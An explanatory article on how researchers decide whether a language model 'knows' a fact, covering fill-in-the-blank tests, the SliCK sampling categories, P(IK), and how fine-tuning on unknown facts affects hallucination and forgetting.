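# What it means for a language model to know an answer

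## What are we asking when we ask whether a language model knows an answer?

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. After developers fit its parameters to an enormous amount of writing, the model can answer questions about history, geography or football without looking anything up. Researchers often say that the model "knows" facts, but they disagree about what would make this true, even in ordinary cases.

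Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, for the capital of Toledo District in Belize. The right answer is Punta Gorda. They asked the question ten times, each time after a different set of four solved examples. The model always chose the most probable next piece of text, so chance played no part in its answers. It answered "Belmopan", the national capital, after one set of examples and "Punta Gorda" after another, although the question and the model's parameters were the same both times.

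Does the model know the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda is an obscure town in a district of under forty thousand people, so the model seems unlikely to have guessed it by luck, which suggests that it knows the answer. But a person who knew the answer would be unlikely to switch to Belmopan after seeing a few other questions first.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position and in each of its layers it computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state. The last layer's vector at the last position yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities by this rule:

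pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Each probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so random sampling would draw the lowest-scoring token about once in sixty tries, compared with once in eleven at T = 1. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, and T = 0 by convention means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

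Temperature never changes how the tokens rank for a given prompt, so each prompt has one greedy answer. The switch from Belmopan to Punta Gorda must therefore come from the solved examples, which change the hidden states and, through them, the scores.

An answer usually spans several tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable answer. Suppose one answer starts with a token of probability 0.5 and its best continuation has probability 0.4, while another starts with a token of probability 0.3 and its best continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the first answer, which has a total probability of 0.20, although the second has 0.27.

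The solved examples form a few-shot prompt. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of PaLM 2-S that had not been specially trained to follow instructions, so the examples show it the expected format, a question followed by a short answer. All four examples use the same relation as the question being tested. For instance, a question about where one place is located follows four about where other places are located. The task is closed-book question answering, which means the model answers from its parameters alone, without documents or search.

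Most facts in such tests are triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Toledo District, capital, Punta Gorda). A triple is easy to turn into a question with a short answer, which is easy to mark.

Researchers can also record a model's hidden states while it processes many question-answer pairs, label each pair right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden states. If the probe does well on questions outside its training set, the hidden states contain some information that correlates with correctness, regardless of what the model would have answered.

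### Fill-in-the-blank tests and the lower bound

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed a simple early rule that counts a model as knowing a fact if it can fill in the missing object in a sentence expressing that fact, such as "Dante was born in ___". Their test set, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), had one hand-written template per relation for the facts it took from Wikidata, a public database of triples. It allowed only single-token answers, which each model had to rank against about 21,000 others.

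The best performer was the larger version of BERT, a Google model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. On some 34,000 facts from 41 relations, it ranked the right word first in 32.3% of cases, in the top ten in around 60%, and in the top hundred in about 80%. So BERT "knew" anywhere from a third to four fifths of these facts, depending on how highly it had to rank the right word. The usual rule requires first place, which can be harsh. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT gave Rome and Florence the same reported probability, about 0.17 each, but ranked Rome first. Florence is correct, so the rule counts this as a fact BERT does not know.

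Petroni and colleagues saw that the wording of the template also affected their scores, which they described as a lower bound on what the models know. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise that bound without changing the model. They collected new templates from Wikipedia sentences that mention both subject and object, and made others by translating existing templates into German and back. On the smaller BERT, the best single template per relation raised accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many templates, with weights learned on separate facts, raised it to 39.6%. Small edits could have large effects. For example, changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for a player's position raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points.

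One of their examples shows how such a gain can arise. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first with a probability of about 0.35 and Microsoft, the right answer, second with about 0.11. Given "DirectX is created by ___", it ranked Microsoft first, again with about 0.11, and Intel's probability fell to 0.10. The verdict changed from "does not know" to "knows" because a wrong answer became less probable, while the probability of the right answer barely moved.

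The argument for a lower bound is that a model may have met a fact in a sentence quite unlike the tester's template, so a model that fails under one template may still succeed under another. That seems right, but the argument also requires every success to be a sign of knowledge, and a model can get some answers right by guessing a common object. More than half of the answers in the native-language relation are "French", and a program that always names the most common object for each relation scores 22.0% on the whole test. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a stricter average that gives every distinct object equal weight. Constant guessing scores 2.2% on this average, and the better prompts raise BERT from 22.8% to 26.6%, which is less than half the gain they produce on the ordinary average.

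The problem grows with the number of attempts. If a fact counts as known when any one of the collected templates produces the right word, the smaller BERT reaches 52.6%, but we can't tell how much of the increase comes from knowledge and how much from extra chances to guess.

Fill-in-the-blank tests suit BERT better than later models, most of which write from left to right and cannot use the words after a blank. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that these tests can underestimate how much such models recall. Researchers have since built question-answering datasets for left-to-right models, including the one that contains the Toledo question.

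### Behaviour or internal state

Current answers to the question of what knowing amounts to fall into two families.

The first view defines knowledge by what the model does. Gekhman and colleagues hold that a model knows the answer to a question if it generates that answer when prompted. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, also define knowledge by output, but instead of asking individual questions, they ask a model for every fact it has about a person, place or event and check the list against Wikipedia and web pages. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition and that theirs is one of several options.

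Even if we agree to judge knowledge by behaviour, we can still disagree about whether PaLM 2-S knows the capital in the Toledo case. It does if one correct answer is enough, but not if it must answer correctly after every set of examples. We could also report the share of correct answers and treat knowledge as a matter of degree.

The second family treats knowledge as information the model holds internally, and the model's answers as evidence of that information, sometimes poor evidence. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give several reasons to distrust a single generated answer. It varies with phrasing and decoding method, greedy decoding can miss an answer to which the model assigns a higher probability, and a model that produces "NYC" may still fail to treat "New York City" as correct. They instead test whether the model can be used to score right answers above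 plausible wrong ones. The score can come from the output probabilities, which an observer can read without access to the model's internals, or from a probe on the hidden states. When the probe ranks answers better than any score based on output probabilities, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

For Toledo District, this second approach would test whether Punta Gorda gets a higher score than Belmopan and other towns, regardless of which one the model writes. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) goes further and tests whether the same internal representations support a correct answer each time, or whether the model arrives at it differently under different prompts.

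### What depends on the choice

The criterion determines what counts as a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would restrict the word to confident errors and divide these by whether the model knows the right answer. An error is a "semantic illusion" if the model can be brought to answer correctly by some change of wording, instruction or decoding setting that adds no hints. If no such change works, the error is a "confabulation". "Belmopan" would be a semantic illusion, provided that swapping the solved examples counts as such a change.

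Like the lower bound, their labels can change in only one direction. Another rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the confabulation rate is only an upper limit on the share of answers the model cannot access. Researchers often skip this test. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on hallucination. Of those that concluded a model needed outside knowledge, roughly three in four had never checked whether a different phrasing or setting would be enough.

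*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) instead defines a hallucination as any claim that the model's training data does not support, whether or not the claim is true. Even "Punta Gorda" would be a hallucination if nothing in the training data supported it.

Which facts count as new in fine-tuning also depends on the criterion for knowing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and the Toledo question comes from an experiment on what happens when those examples contain facts new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts into four grades by how often the model answered correctly. After long training on facts it had never got right, the model answered 25.8% of test questions correctly. After equally long training on facts like the Toledo one, which it had got right after some prompts and wrong after others,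 it answered 43.2% correctly. Training on the unknown facts also lowered accuracy on questions that the original model always got right under greedy decoding, to only 55.8%. A tester who had tried a single prompt and seen "Belmopan" would have classed the Toledo fact as new, and so mixed facts the model sometimes gets right with facts it never does.

A wrong answer may not show ignorance. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) took questions that three mid-sized models had answered correctly in all six attempts under a neutral prompt, and asked them again in other settings. Between 4% and 24% of the new answers were wrong. The higher rates came from prompts that contained false answers, but the models also made errors when the new prompt only asked for factual and precise answers.

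Adding an instruction to be accurate regardless of problems in the text repaired between 9% and 51% of these errors. The same instruction helped in about 1% to 3% of cases when the models had never answered the question correctly. Part of that gap comes from selection, because the first group includes only questions for which a working prompt had already been found. Even so, better prompting can help with the first group, while the second mostly needs an outside source or an admission that the model has no answer.

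The distinction affects where developers of the largest models should spend effort. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a model gets the same accuracy score whether it lacks a fact or stores it but cannot retrieve it. More training data or a bigger model might fix the first problem, while the second calls for work on how the model uses what it has stored. By their behavioural measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store 95–98% of the facts tested.

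A language model may return nothing even when it has the facts it was asked for. When Giordano and Razniewski asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for all the facts it had about each of 100 real people, it returned an empty list for 32 of them, compared with at most 16 of 100 in any other category, such as places or events. They suspect that safety training has taught the model to withhold facts about individuals. If they are right, the model has facts about some of those 32 people, but a test that counts only correct statements gives it a zero for them, the same score as a model that has no facts about them.

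## How does the sampling criterion decide that a model knows an answer?

Under the sampling criterion, a model knows an answer if it generates that answer often enough. Researchers who judge knowledge by behaviour ask the same question many times and count the correct answers, because a model's answer can change with the solved examples in the prompt and, at temperatures above 0, by chance.

### P(True) and P(IK)

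In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used such counts to train Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict their own success. They defined two probabilities, one for a proposed answer and one for a question.

The first, P(True), needs no extra training. The model samples an answer and is then asked, in a new prompt containing the question and that answer, whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). With no solved examples in the prompt, the values were mostly near 50%. They became more informative when the prompt contained twenty solved examples, or when it first listed five answers the model had sampled for the same question. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were then right far more often than the model's answers overall.

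P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model will answer a question correctly when sampled at T = 1. It does not refer to any particular answer. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" into the training set and 10 copies labelled "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model, which gives a probability p at the last token of the question, and trained the whole model to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For this one question the loss is

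L(p) = −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

which is smallest where 20/p = 10/(1 − p), so at p = 2/3. The copies are just a convenient way of telling the model that it gets this question right two times in three.

On trivia questions outside the training set, the largest model's P(IK) separated questions the model usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the model was trained on trivia alone, the AUROC for completing passages from stories was 0.606, and it rose to 0.853 when the training data included that task.

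To check whether P(IK) measures more than how hard a question is for models in general, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size with different training data, on questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. So P(IK) partly depends on the particular model, but the differences were only five to seven percentage points.

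The label also has a problem because it depends on counting correct answers, which a model can produce by guessing. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". About three quarters of those numbers are composite, so a model that picks a number from the range at random scores about 0.75 without knowing what "composite" means.

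Text in the prompt can also affect whether a model knows an answer. The 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. This increase makes sense if we want to measure whether the model can answer, but if we want to measure what its parameters store, we have to keep such material out of the prompt.

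### Four categories from 170 answers

Gekhman and colleagues call their four-grade scheme SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). For each question, they prompted PaLM 2-S with ten random sets of four solved examples. With each set, the model gave one greedy answer, as in the Toledo case, and 16 sampled answers at T = 0.5. That makes 10 × (1 + 16) = 170 answers per question, and more than 15 million for the whole dataset.

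They graded by exact match with the reference answer. To check how strict this was, they read 100 answers that had been marked wrong. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were right but more or less specific than the reference. A model that always used a different name for the right place could therefore have every answer marked wrong. In later work, Gekhman and colleagues used another language model to grade answers and reported clear improvements over exact matching.

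The grades give two estimates of P(Correct). P₀ is the share of the 10 greedy answers that are correct, and P₊ is the same share for the 160 sampled answers. These estimates define the following categories.

| Category | Definition | Example question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P₀ = 1 | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < P₀ < 1 | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda |
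| WeaklyKnown | P₀ = 0 and P₊ > 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist |
| Unknown | P₀ = 0 and P₊ = 0 | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County |

The first three categories make up "Known". A single correct answer in 170 attempts is enough to count as Known, on the reasoning that a model which sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. Within Known, the category depends on the greedy answers, because a model that really knows something should give the answer consistently.

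Here are four invented questions with their counts:

| Question | Correct greedy answers (of 10) | Correct samples (of 160) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 118 | HighlyKnown |
| B | 1 | 9 | MaybeKnown |
| C | 0 | 56 | WeaklyKnown |
| D | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

Question A is HighlyKnown although more than a quarter of its samples are wrong. The model gives the right answer in 35% of its samples for C and in about 6% for B, but B gets the higher category. This can happen if the right answer to C is always the model's second choice, so that sampling often produces it but greedy decoding never does. B's nine correct samples could all come from the one prompt that also produced a correct greedy answer. The categories therefore don't simply rank questions by how often the model is right. Later studies have defined the categories differently. For example, *When to Trust Context* (2025) uses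 the sampled answers alone and requires only 85% of them to be correct for HighlyKnown.

In the full dataset, 24% of the questions were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. The shares differ a lot between relations. In the training data, about 71% of the questions about which country something was created in were HighlyKnown, compared with under 4% of the questions about where someone was educated. PaLM 2-S may have learned more about countries of origin. The definitions also don't correct for guessing, and a guessed country is more likely to be right than a guessed school because there are far fewer countries.

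### Do the categories track anything?

Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that any such scheme is hard to evaluate because nobody has a ground truth for what a model knows. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same problem with their own sampling test in *Stick to What You Know*, since they can only approximate a model's knowledge from its behaviour.

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the categories predict something they were not built from, the model's accuracy after fine-tuning. They trained copies of the model on 6,142 questions from a single category and tested them on different questions, which they had sorted by category before the training. No person, place or other entity appeared in both sets, so the training could not supply the test answers. If the Unknown label is right, the fine-tuned model should still fail the test questions labelled Unknown.

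The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of these models. "Short" training ends when accuracy on a separate development set peaks, usually after five to ten passes through the data, and "long" training lasts 50 passes.

| Fine-tuned on | Training | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | short | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| MaybeKnown | short | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
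| Unknown | short | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| MaybeKnown | long | 97.5 | 68.2 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| Unknown | long | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

No version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown questions correctly. Accuracy on the other categories also follows the expected order, with the biggest drop between MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown. WeaklyKnown facts count as Known, but the models in the table got at least 87% of them wrong.

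This is decent evidence that SliCK measures something stable about the model. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the Unknown facts, because the test uses the model's answers in one setting to predict its answers in another. If PaLM 2-S stored a fact in a form that neither the ten prompts nor the fine-tuning could bring out, the results would be the same.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried P(True) as an alternative to SliCK. They gave PaLM 2-S the reference answer to each test question, asked whether it was true, and labelled the fact unknown if P(True) fell below a threshold, trying every possible threshold. When the two methods labelled a similar share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of P(True)'s "unknown" questions than of SliCK's. They call this comparison preliminary, and it somewhat favours SliCK, because SliCK and the test both measure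 whether the model produces the right answer, while P(True) measures whether it accepts an answer it is given.

Using fewer than ten prompts made SliCK worse. The model's accuracy on the questions labelled Unknown went up, presumably because it had fewer chances to answer them correctly during labelling.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Many researchers suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. Testing this requires identifying which facts the model doesn't know, and Gekhman and colleagues used SliCK to do so. They built training sets of constant size with different proportions of Unknown facts and followed each model through 50 passes over its training set.

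The models learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the Known ones. When accuracy on the development set peaked, they had learned most of the Known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones, and at that point removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. The damage came later, as the models gradually learned the Unknown facts too. A linear regression over all the training sets and passes gave

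accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (N_kn / |D|) − 8.3 · (N_unk / |D|)

where |D| is the size of the training set, and N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned to answer correctly. The equation accounts for 86% of the variance in test accuracy (R² = 0.86). For relations that did not appear in the training data at all, the coefficients were smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0, but they had the same signs. So learning where some obscure places are located made the model worse at saying who founded a company.

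A regression like this can't show by itself that the Unknown facts caused the harm, because a model has always trained for longer by the time it has learned them. The comparison with filtered training sets is better evidence, because long training without the Unknown examples did hardly any damage.

The linear equation is also only approximate. For a half-Unknown training set that the model has learned completely, it gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%, and the measured accuracy was 38.8%. For a set of only Unknown facts, it gives 28.6%, and the measured accuracy was 25.8%. The equation underestimates accuracy for the mixed set and overestimates it for the other, which is what we would expect if the harm grows faster once most of the facts are Unknown.

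In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that pattern with invented biographies, which let them control exactly what a small Qwen model had seen before. As they replaced known facts of one type, such as people's universities, with unknown ones, accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply. When they also deleted the remaining known facts of that type, accuracy fell steeply even with few unknown facts. They conclude that whether some type of fact in the training set is entirely new matters more than how much of the whole set is new.

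Becker and colleagues found a different departure from the line in more realistic data. They edited the answers in a general instruction dataset so that the base model could recall all, half or none of the factual claims that depended on stored knowledge. Models trained on each version then wrote short biographies. Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims in these biographies when all the training claims were known, 39.5% when half were and 39.1% when none were, so training on half was almost no better than training on none. But the model trained only on known claims also declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 for the half-known model and 4 for the model trained on none, so part of its advantage comes from avoiding people it knew little about.

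Gekhman and colleagues had tried to teach that kind of caution directly, by replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were Unknown, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 43.0% after short training to 38.8% after long training. The relabelled model's accuracy stayed at 61.8% on the questions it answered, but after short training it answered only 58.7% of them all. It therefore gave correct answers to about 36% of all the questions, fewer than the ordinary model's 43%. So there must have been a fair number of questions that the ordinary model answered correctly and the relabelled model either got wrong or answered with "I don't know".

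### Has the fine-tuned model stopped knowing?

PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly after short training on Unknown facts, but only 55.8% after long training. It may no longer have known the answers it missed, or it may have still known them without giving them.

The SliCK labels can't show whether the fine-tuned model has forgotten an answer it gets wrong, because they describe the model before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model with one fixed instruction and did not repeat the 170 runs. They say in a footnote that the model may still encode something about the answer or may have forgotten it completely, and they count both cases as hallucination. In the main text, they suggest that the model learned to answer without relying on what it knows, since its performance also got worse on unrelated kinds of question.

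Their 2024 study covered only one model, which they list as a limitation. The basic result has held up since. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorted facts into five levels of mastery for five Llama models. After training on 1,920 facts that it had never got right, Llama 3 8B answered about 83% of the best-known test questions correctly, compared with 93% after training on well-known facts. The paper also found that facts of middling mastery made the best training data overall, much as MaybeKnown facts had for PaLM 2-S.

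In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other HighlyKnown questions peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy finished at about 96%.

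They disagree with the 2024 explanation. If the model is learning a bad habit, it should learn it equally well from any unknown fact. They tested this with invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million facts, its accuracy on real locations fell by 39 points after training on the name-like places and by at most 4 after training on the codes. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 facts, they also made names that were part word and part code. The accuracy loss grew steadily as the model's hidden states for the invented names became more similar to those for real cities, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for the most realistic names.

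That is hard to explain by a general habit of guessing, at least for this one relation. Kaplan and colleagues propose interference instead. In their account, when the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the same change in its parameters also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. They call the result "factual forgetting", but acknowledge that some of it may be impaired recall of facts the model still stores.

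Researchers have tried to tell these apart in several studies by recovering the answers without teaching them to the model again. Ye and colleagues took the parameters that fine-tuning had changed most and reset them to their original values. For Llama 3 8B trained on facts it had never got right, resetting 40% of the parameters raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 55.4%. This shows that much of the fine-tuning was unhelpful, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still had the facts, because restoring the old parameters may also restore whatever fine-tuning had overwritten.

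Dang and colleagues found that after training on unknown facts, the model attended less to the person's name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored its attention to the name and much of its accuracy. The added facts were about people who were not in the test, so they could not have supplied the missing answers.

The most direct evidence comes from Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, with each group's hometowns, employers and other attributes drawn from a separate list. Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose attributes all came from B's list. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed early in the fine-tuning, partly recovered even though nobody from group A appeared again, and later declined slowly.

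Training on other people can't have taught the model where the members of group A live, so at least the facts that came back must have been there during the collapse. To see what had hidden them, Palit and colleagues split the change in the model's scores for each old fact a after t training steps into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here z_a is the list of scores for all possible next tokens, c is the average change over all of group A's facts about the same attribute, and v_a is the part of the change particular to this fact. Suppose someone's hometown is Boston, which scores 6, while the next city on A's list scores 4 and the best city on B's list scores 3. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every city on B's list, B's best city reaches 7 and the model gives the wrong answer, although Boston still leads A's list by 2. When Palit and colleagues subtracted c from the scores, the collapse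 disappeared. They subtracted the same c for every person, so the correction can't have supplied anyone's hometown. The slow decline remained, and it came from the changes particular to each fact.

The next experiment used OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on ordinary text, and tracked real facts that the model answered correctly at the start. When the model was fine-tuned on invented people with randomly assigned answers, its recall of the old facts collapsed and recovered as before. When it was fine-tuned on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old answers, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing.

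Gekhman and colleagues also fine-tuned on real facts, so PaLM 2-S may be closer to the case without a recovery, where most of the missing answers were hidden. But they trained for 50 passes, and a slow loss can add up over that many. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar sequence in small networks trained on artificial grammars. The networks first stopped using certain rules, though a probe could still read the corresponding information from their hidden states almost perfectly. At that stage, they relearned most of the rules much faster than an untrained network learned them, but after longer fine-tuning they no longer did. The 55.8% therefore probably includes both answers that PaLM 2-S had lost and answers it had only stopped giving, but nobody has measured the proportions.

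The recovery raises a difficulty for the sampling criterion. If we had tested Palit and colleagues' small model with repeated questions during the collapse, we would have concluded that it no longer knew many of the facts about group A. If we had tested it again later, we would have had to conclude that it knew some of them again, after training that didn't include them.

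## How far does the verdict depend on the prompt, the temperature and the number of samples?

Anyone who applies the sampling criterion has to choose the prompts, the temperature, the number of samples and a way of marking the answers. Each of these choices can change whether a fact counts as known, even though the model stays the same.

### The chance of finding a rare answer

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability p each time we sample. If the samples are independent, all n of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one correct answer is

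1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

SliCK, the four-category scheme, takes 160 samples per question in addition to its ten greedy answers. The chance that at least one sample is correct is about 80% if each has a 1% chance of being correct, and about 15% if each has a 0.1% chance. So if the model had a hundred facts that it stated 1% of the time, about eighty would count as Known and twenty as Unknown, purely by chance.

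A run of failures doesn't show that p is zero either. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses a standard upper bound on p for such cases. If all n samples fail, the 95% bound is the value of p that would give a 5% chance of n failures in a row. With 160 samples, solving (1 − p)¹⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 1.9%, and with 50 samples the bound is 5.8%.

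Taking more samples narrows the bound, but a model that samples from its whole vocabulary would eventually produce any short answer, because the temperature formula gives every token some probability, however small. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes a related point about pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. As k grows, pass@k becomes the share of tasks with a success probability above zero. "Known if ever correct" therefore means little without a fixed number of samples. Gekhman and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which gives some answers a probability of exactly zero, but the verdict can then depend on the choice of 40.

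The number of samples can change which of two models looks better. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of further training on problems with automatically checked solutions, warns that the rates of success on the first try and within 256 tries can move in opposite directions. If the same happens with facts, a model could know more after training by one of these measures and less by the other.

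### Samples that share a prompt

The formula assumes independent samples, but SliCK draws its samples in groups of 16, and all 16 samples in a group follow the same four solved examples. A set of examples that leads the model away from the right answer, as in the Toledo case, can make all 16 samples wrong.

Suppose one set in twenty makes the model answer correctly 20% of the time, and the others never do. Averaged over all sets, p is still 1%. But the chance that ten random sets include a helpful one is only 40%, and the chance of at least one correct answer in the 160 samples is 39% instead of 80%. Drawing a thousand samples from each of the same ten sets would raise the latter only to 40%, so new prompts would help much more.

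The upper bound also gets weaker. If ten sets of examples all fail, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of sets would work, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. A fact labeled Unknown could therefore still be one that the model can state after one set of examples in five. This bound applies only to sets of examples in a single format, so we can't infer from ten failures with "Q: What is the capital of Toledo District?" whether the model would answer correctly if the same question came up halfway through a conversation about Belize.

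### Correct by guessing

Repeated sampling also gives a model more chances to guess correctly. If a model can only narrow the answer to twenty possibilities and picks among them at random, its p is 0.05, and the probability that it is right at least once in 160 tries is 99.97%. With 200 possible answers, roughly the number of countries, the probability is still 55%.

Real models can usually do better than random picking by favouring common answers or using hints in the question. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calls this semi-informed guessing, and its rubric rates guessing as a moderate problem once it yields a pass rate of about 10%. That threshold may be reasonable for a single attempt, but a model that guesses correctly 5% of the time falls below it and is still almost certain to succeed at least once in 160 attempts.

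Guessing may explain some of the results for PaLM 2-S. In the training data of Gekhman and colleagues, 45% of the questions about what type of music somebody plays were MaybeKnown and only 3% were HighlyKnown. We would expect this if the model named a popular genre each time and the solved examples influenced which one. It could also have real but shaky knowledge of genres, and we can't tell from these percentages whether it was guessing.

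One remedy is to test relations with very many possible answers. Another is to require more than one success. If we required 16 correct samples out of 160, the random guesser with twenty options would pass less than 1% of the time, but we would also reject real facts that the model states in 5% of its samples. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes reporting the share of tasks that a model solves with at least a given probability, for a range of thresholds, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the cutoff.

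Raising the threshold does little to rule out a popular guess that is often right, such as "French" for somebody's native language. To detect such guesses, we need a baseline, such as how often the model gives the same answer about other people. If it answers "French" for 60% of all politicians, then answering "French" in 60% of the samples for one French politician is no evidence that it knows anything about that person. "Punta Gorda" is stronger evidence of knowledge, since a model is unlikely to give it as the capital of many other districts.

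### Where researchers set the threshold

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) chose facts that are very hard to guess. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for the codes of 800 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical vocabulary with 18,961 entries, in which "ataxia" is HP:0001251. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one of 50 samples at temperature 1 gave the right code. Random guessing among all the codes would meet this criterion for about two of the 800 terms. Their percentages imply that the model met it for roughly 60.

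They then fine-tuned the model on all 800 pairs for 20 passes. It learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge, in 2.9 passes on average, and 69.7% of the others, in 11.4. Terms that the model had got right in at least 10% of its samples took only 1.0 pass, compared with 3.4 for the rest of the latent group. So terms with at least one correct answer in 50 samples tended to be learned faster, and those with more correct answers faster still.

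Guessing frequently used codes could produce part of this pattern, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often each code appears in medical articles. After the adjustment, the model still acquired latent terms at about 2.7 times the rate of the others.

A second experiment, with codes for terms about genes, withheld half of the pairs from training. Of 379 withheld terms that the model had got wrong under greedy decoding, it got 22 right at some point during fine-tuning. Most of these were among the 40 or so terms for which the model had latent knowledge, and almost none of the other terms became right. Fine-tuning never showed the model the withheld codes, so its earlier correct samples probably reflected something it had stored. The fine-tuning may not have taught it anything about these codes, since a small shift in probability could have been enough to make the right code the greedy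 answer.

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the stricter tests. Like SliCK, it calls a fact HighlyKnown only if the model answers correctly after all ten sets of solved examples, but it has no category for facts the model gets right only in extra random samples. Without those samples, SliCK's Unknown share would rise from 36% to 53%, because every WeaklyKnown fact would become Unknown. For Llama 3.1 8B, 13% of the paper's 21,036 questions were HighlyKnown, 19% MaybeKnown and 68% Unknown.

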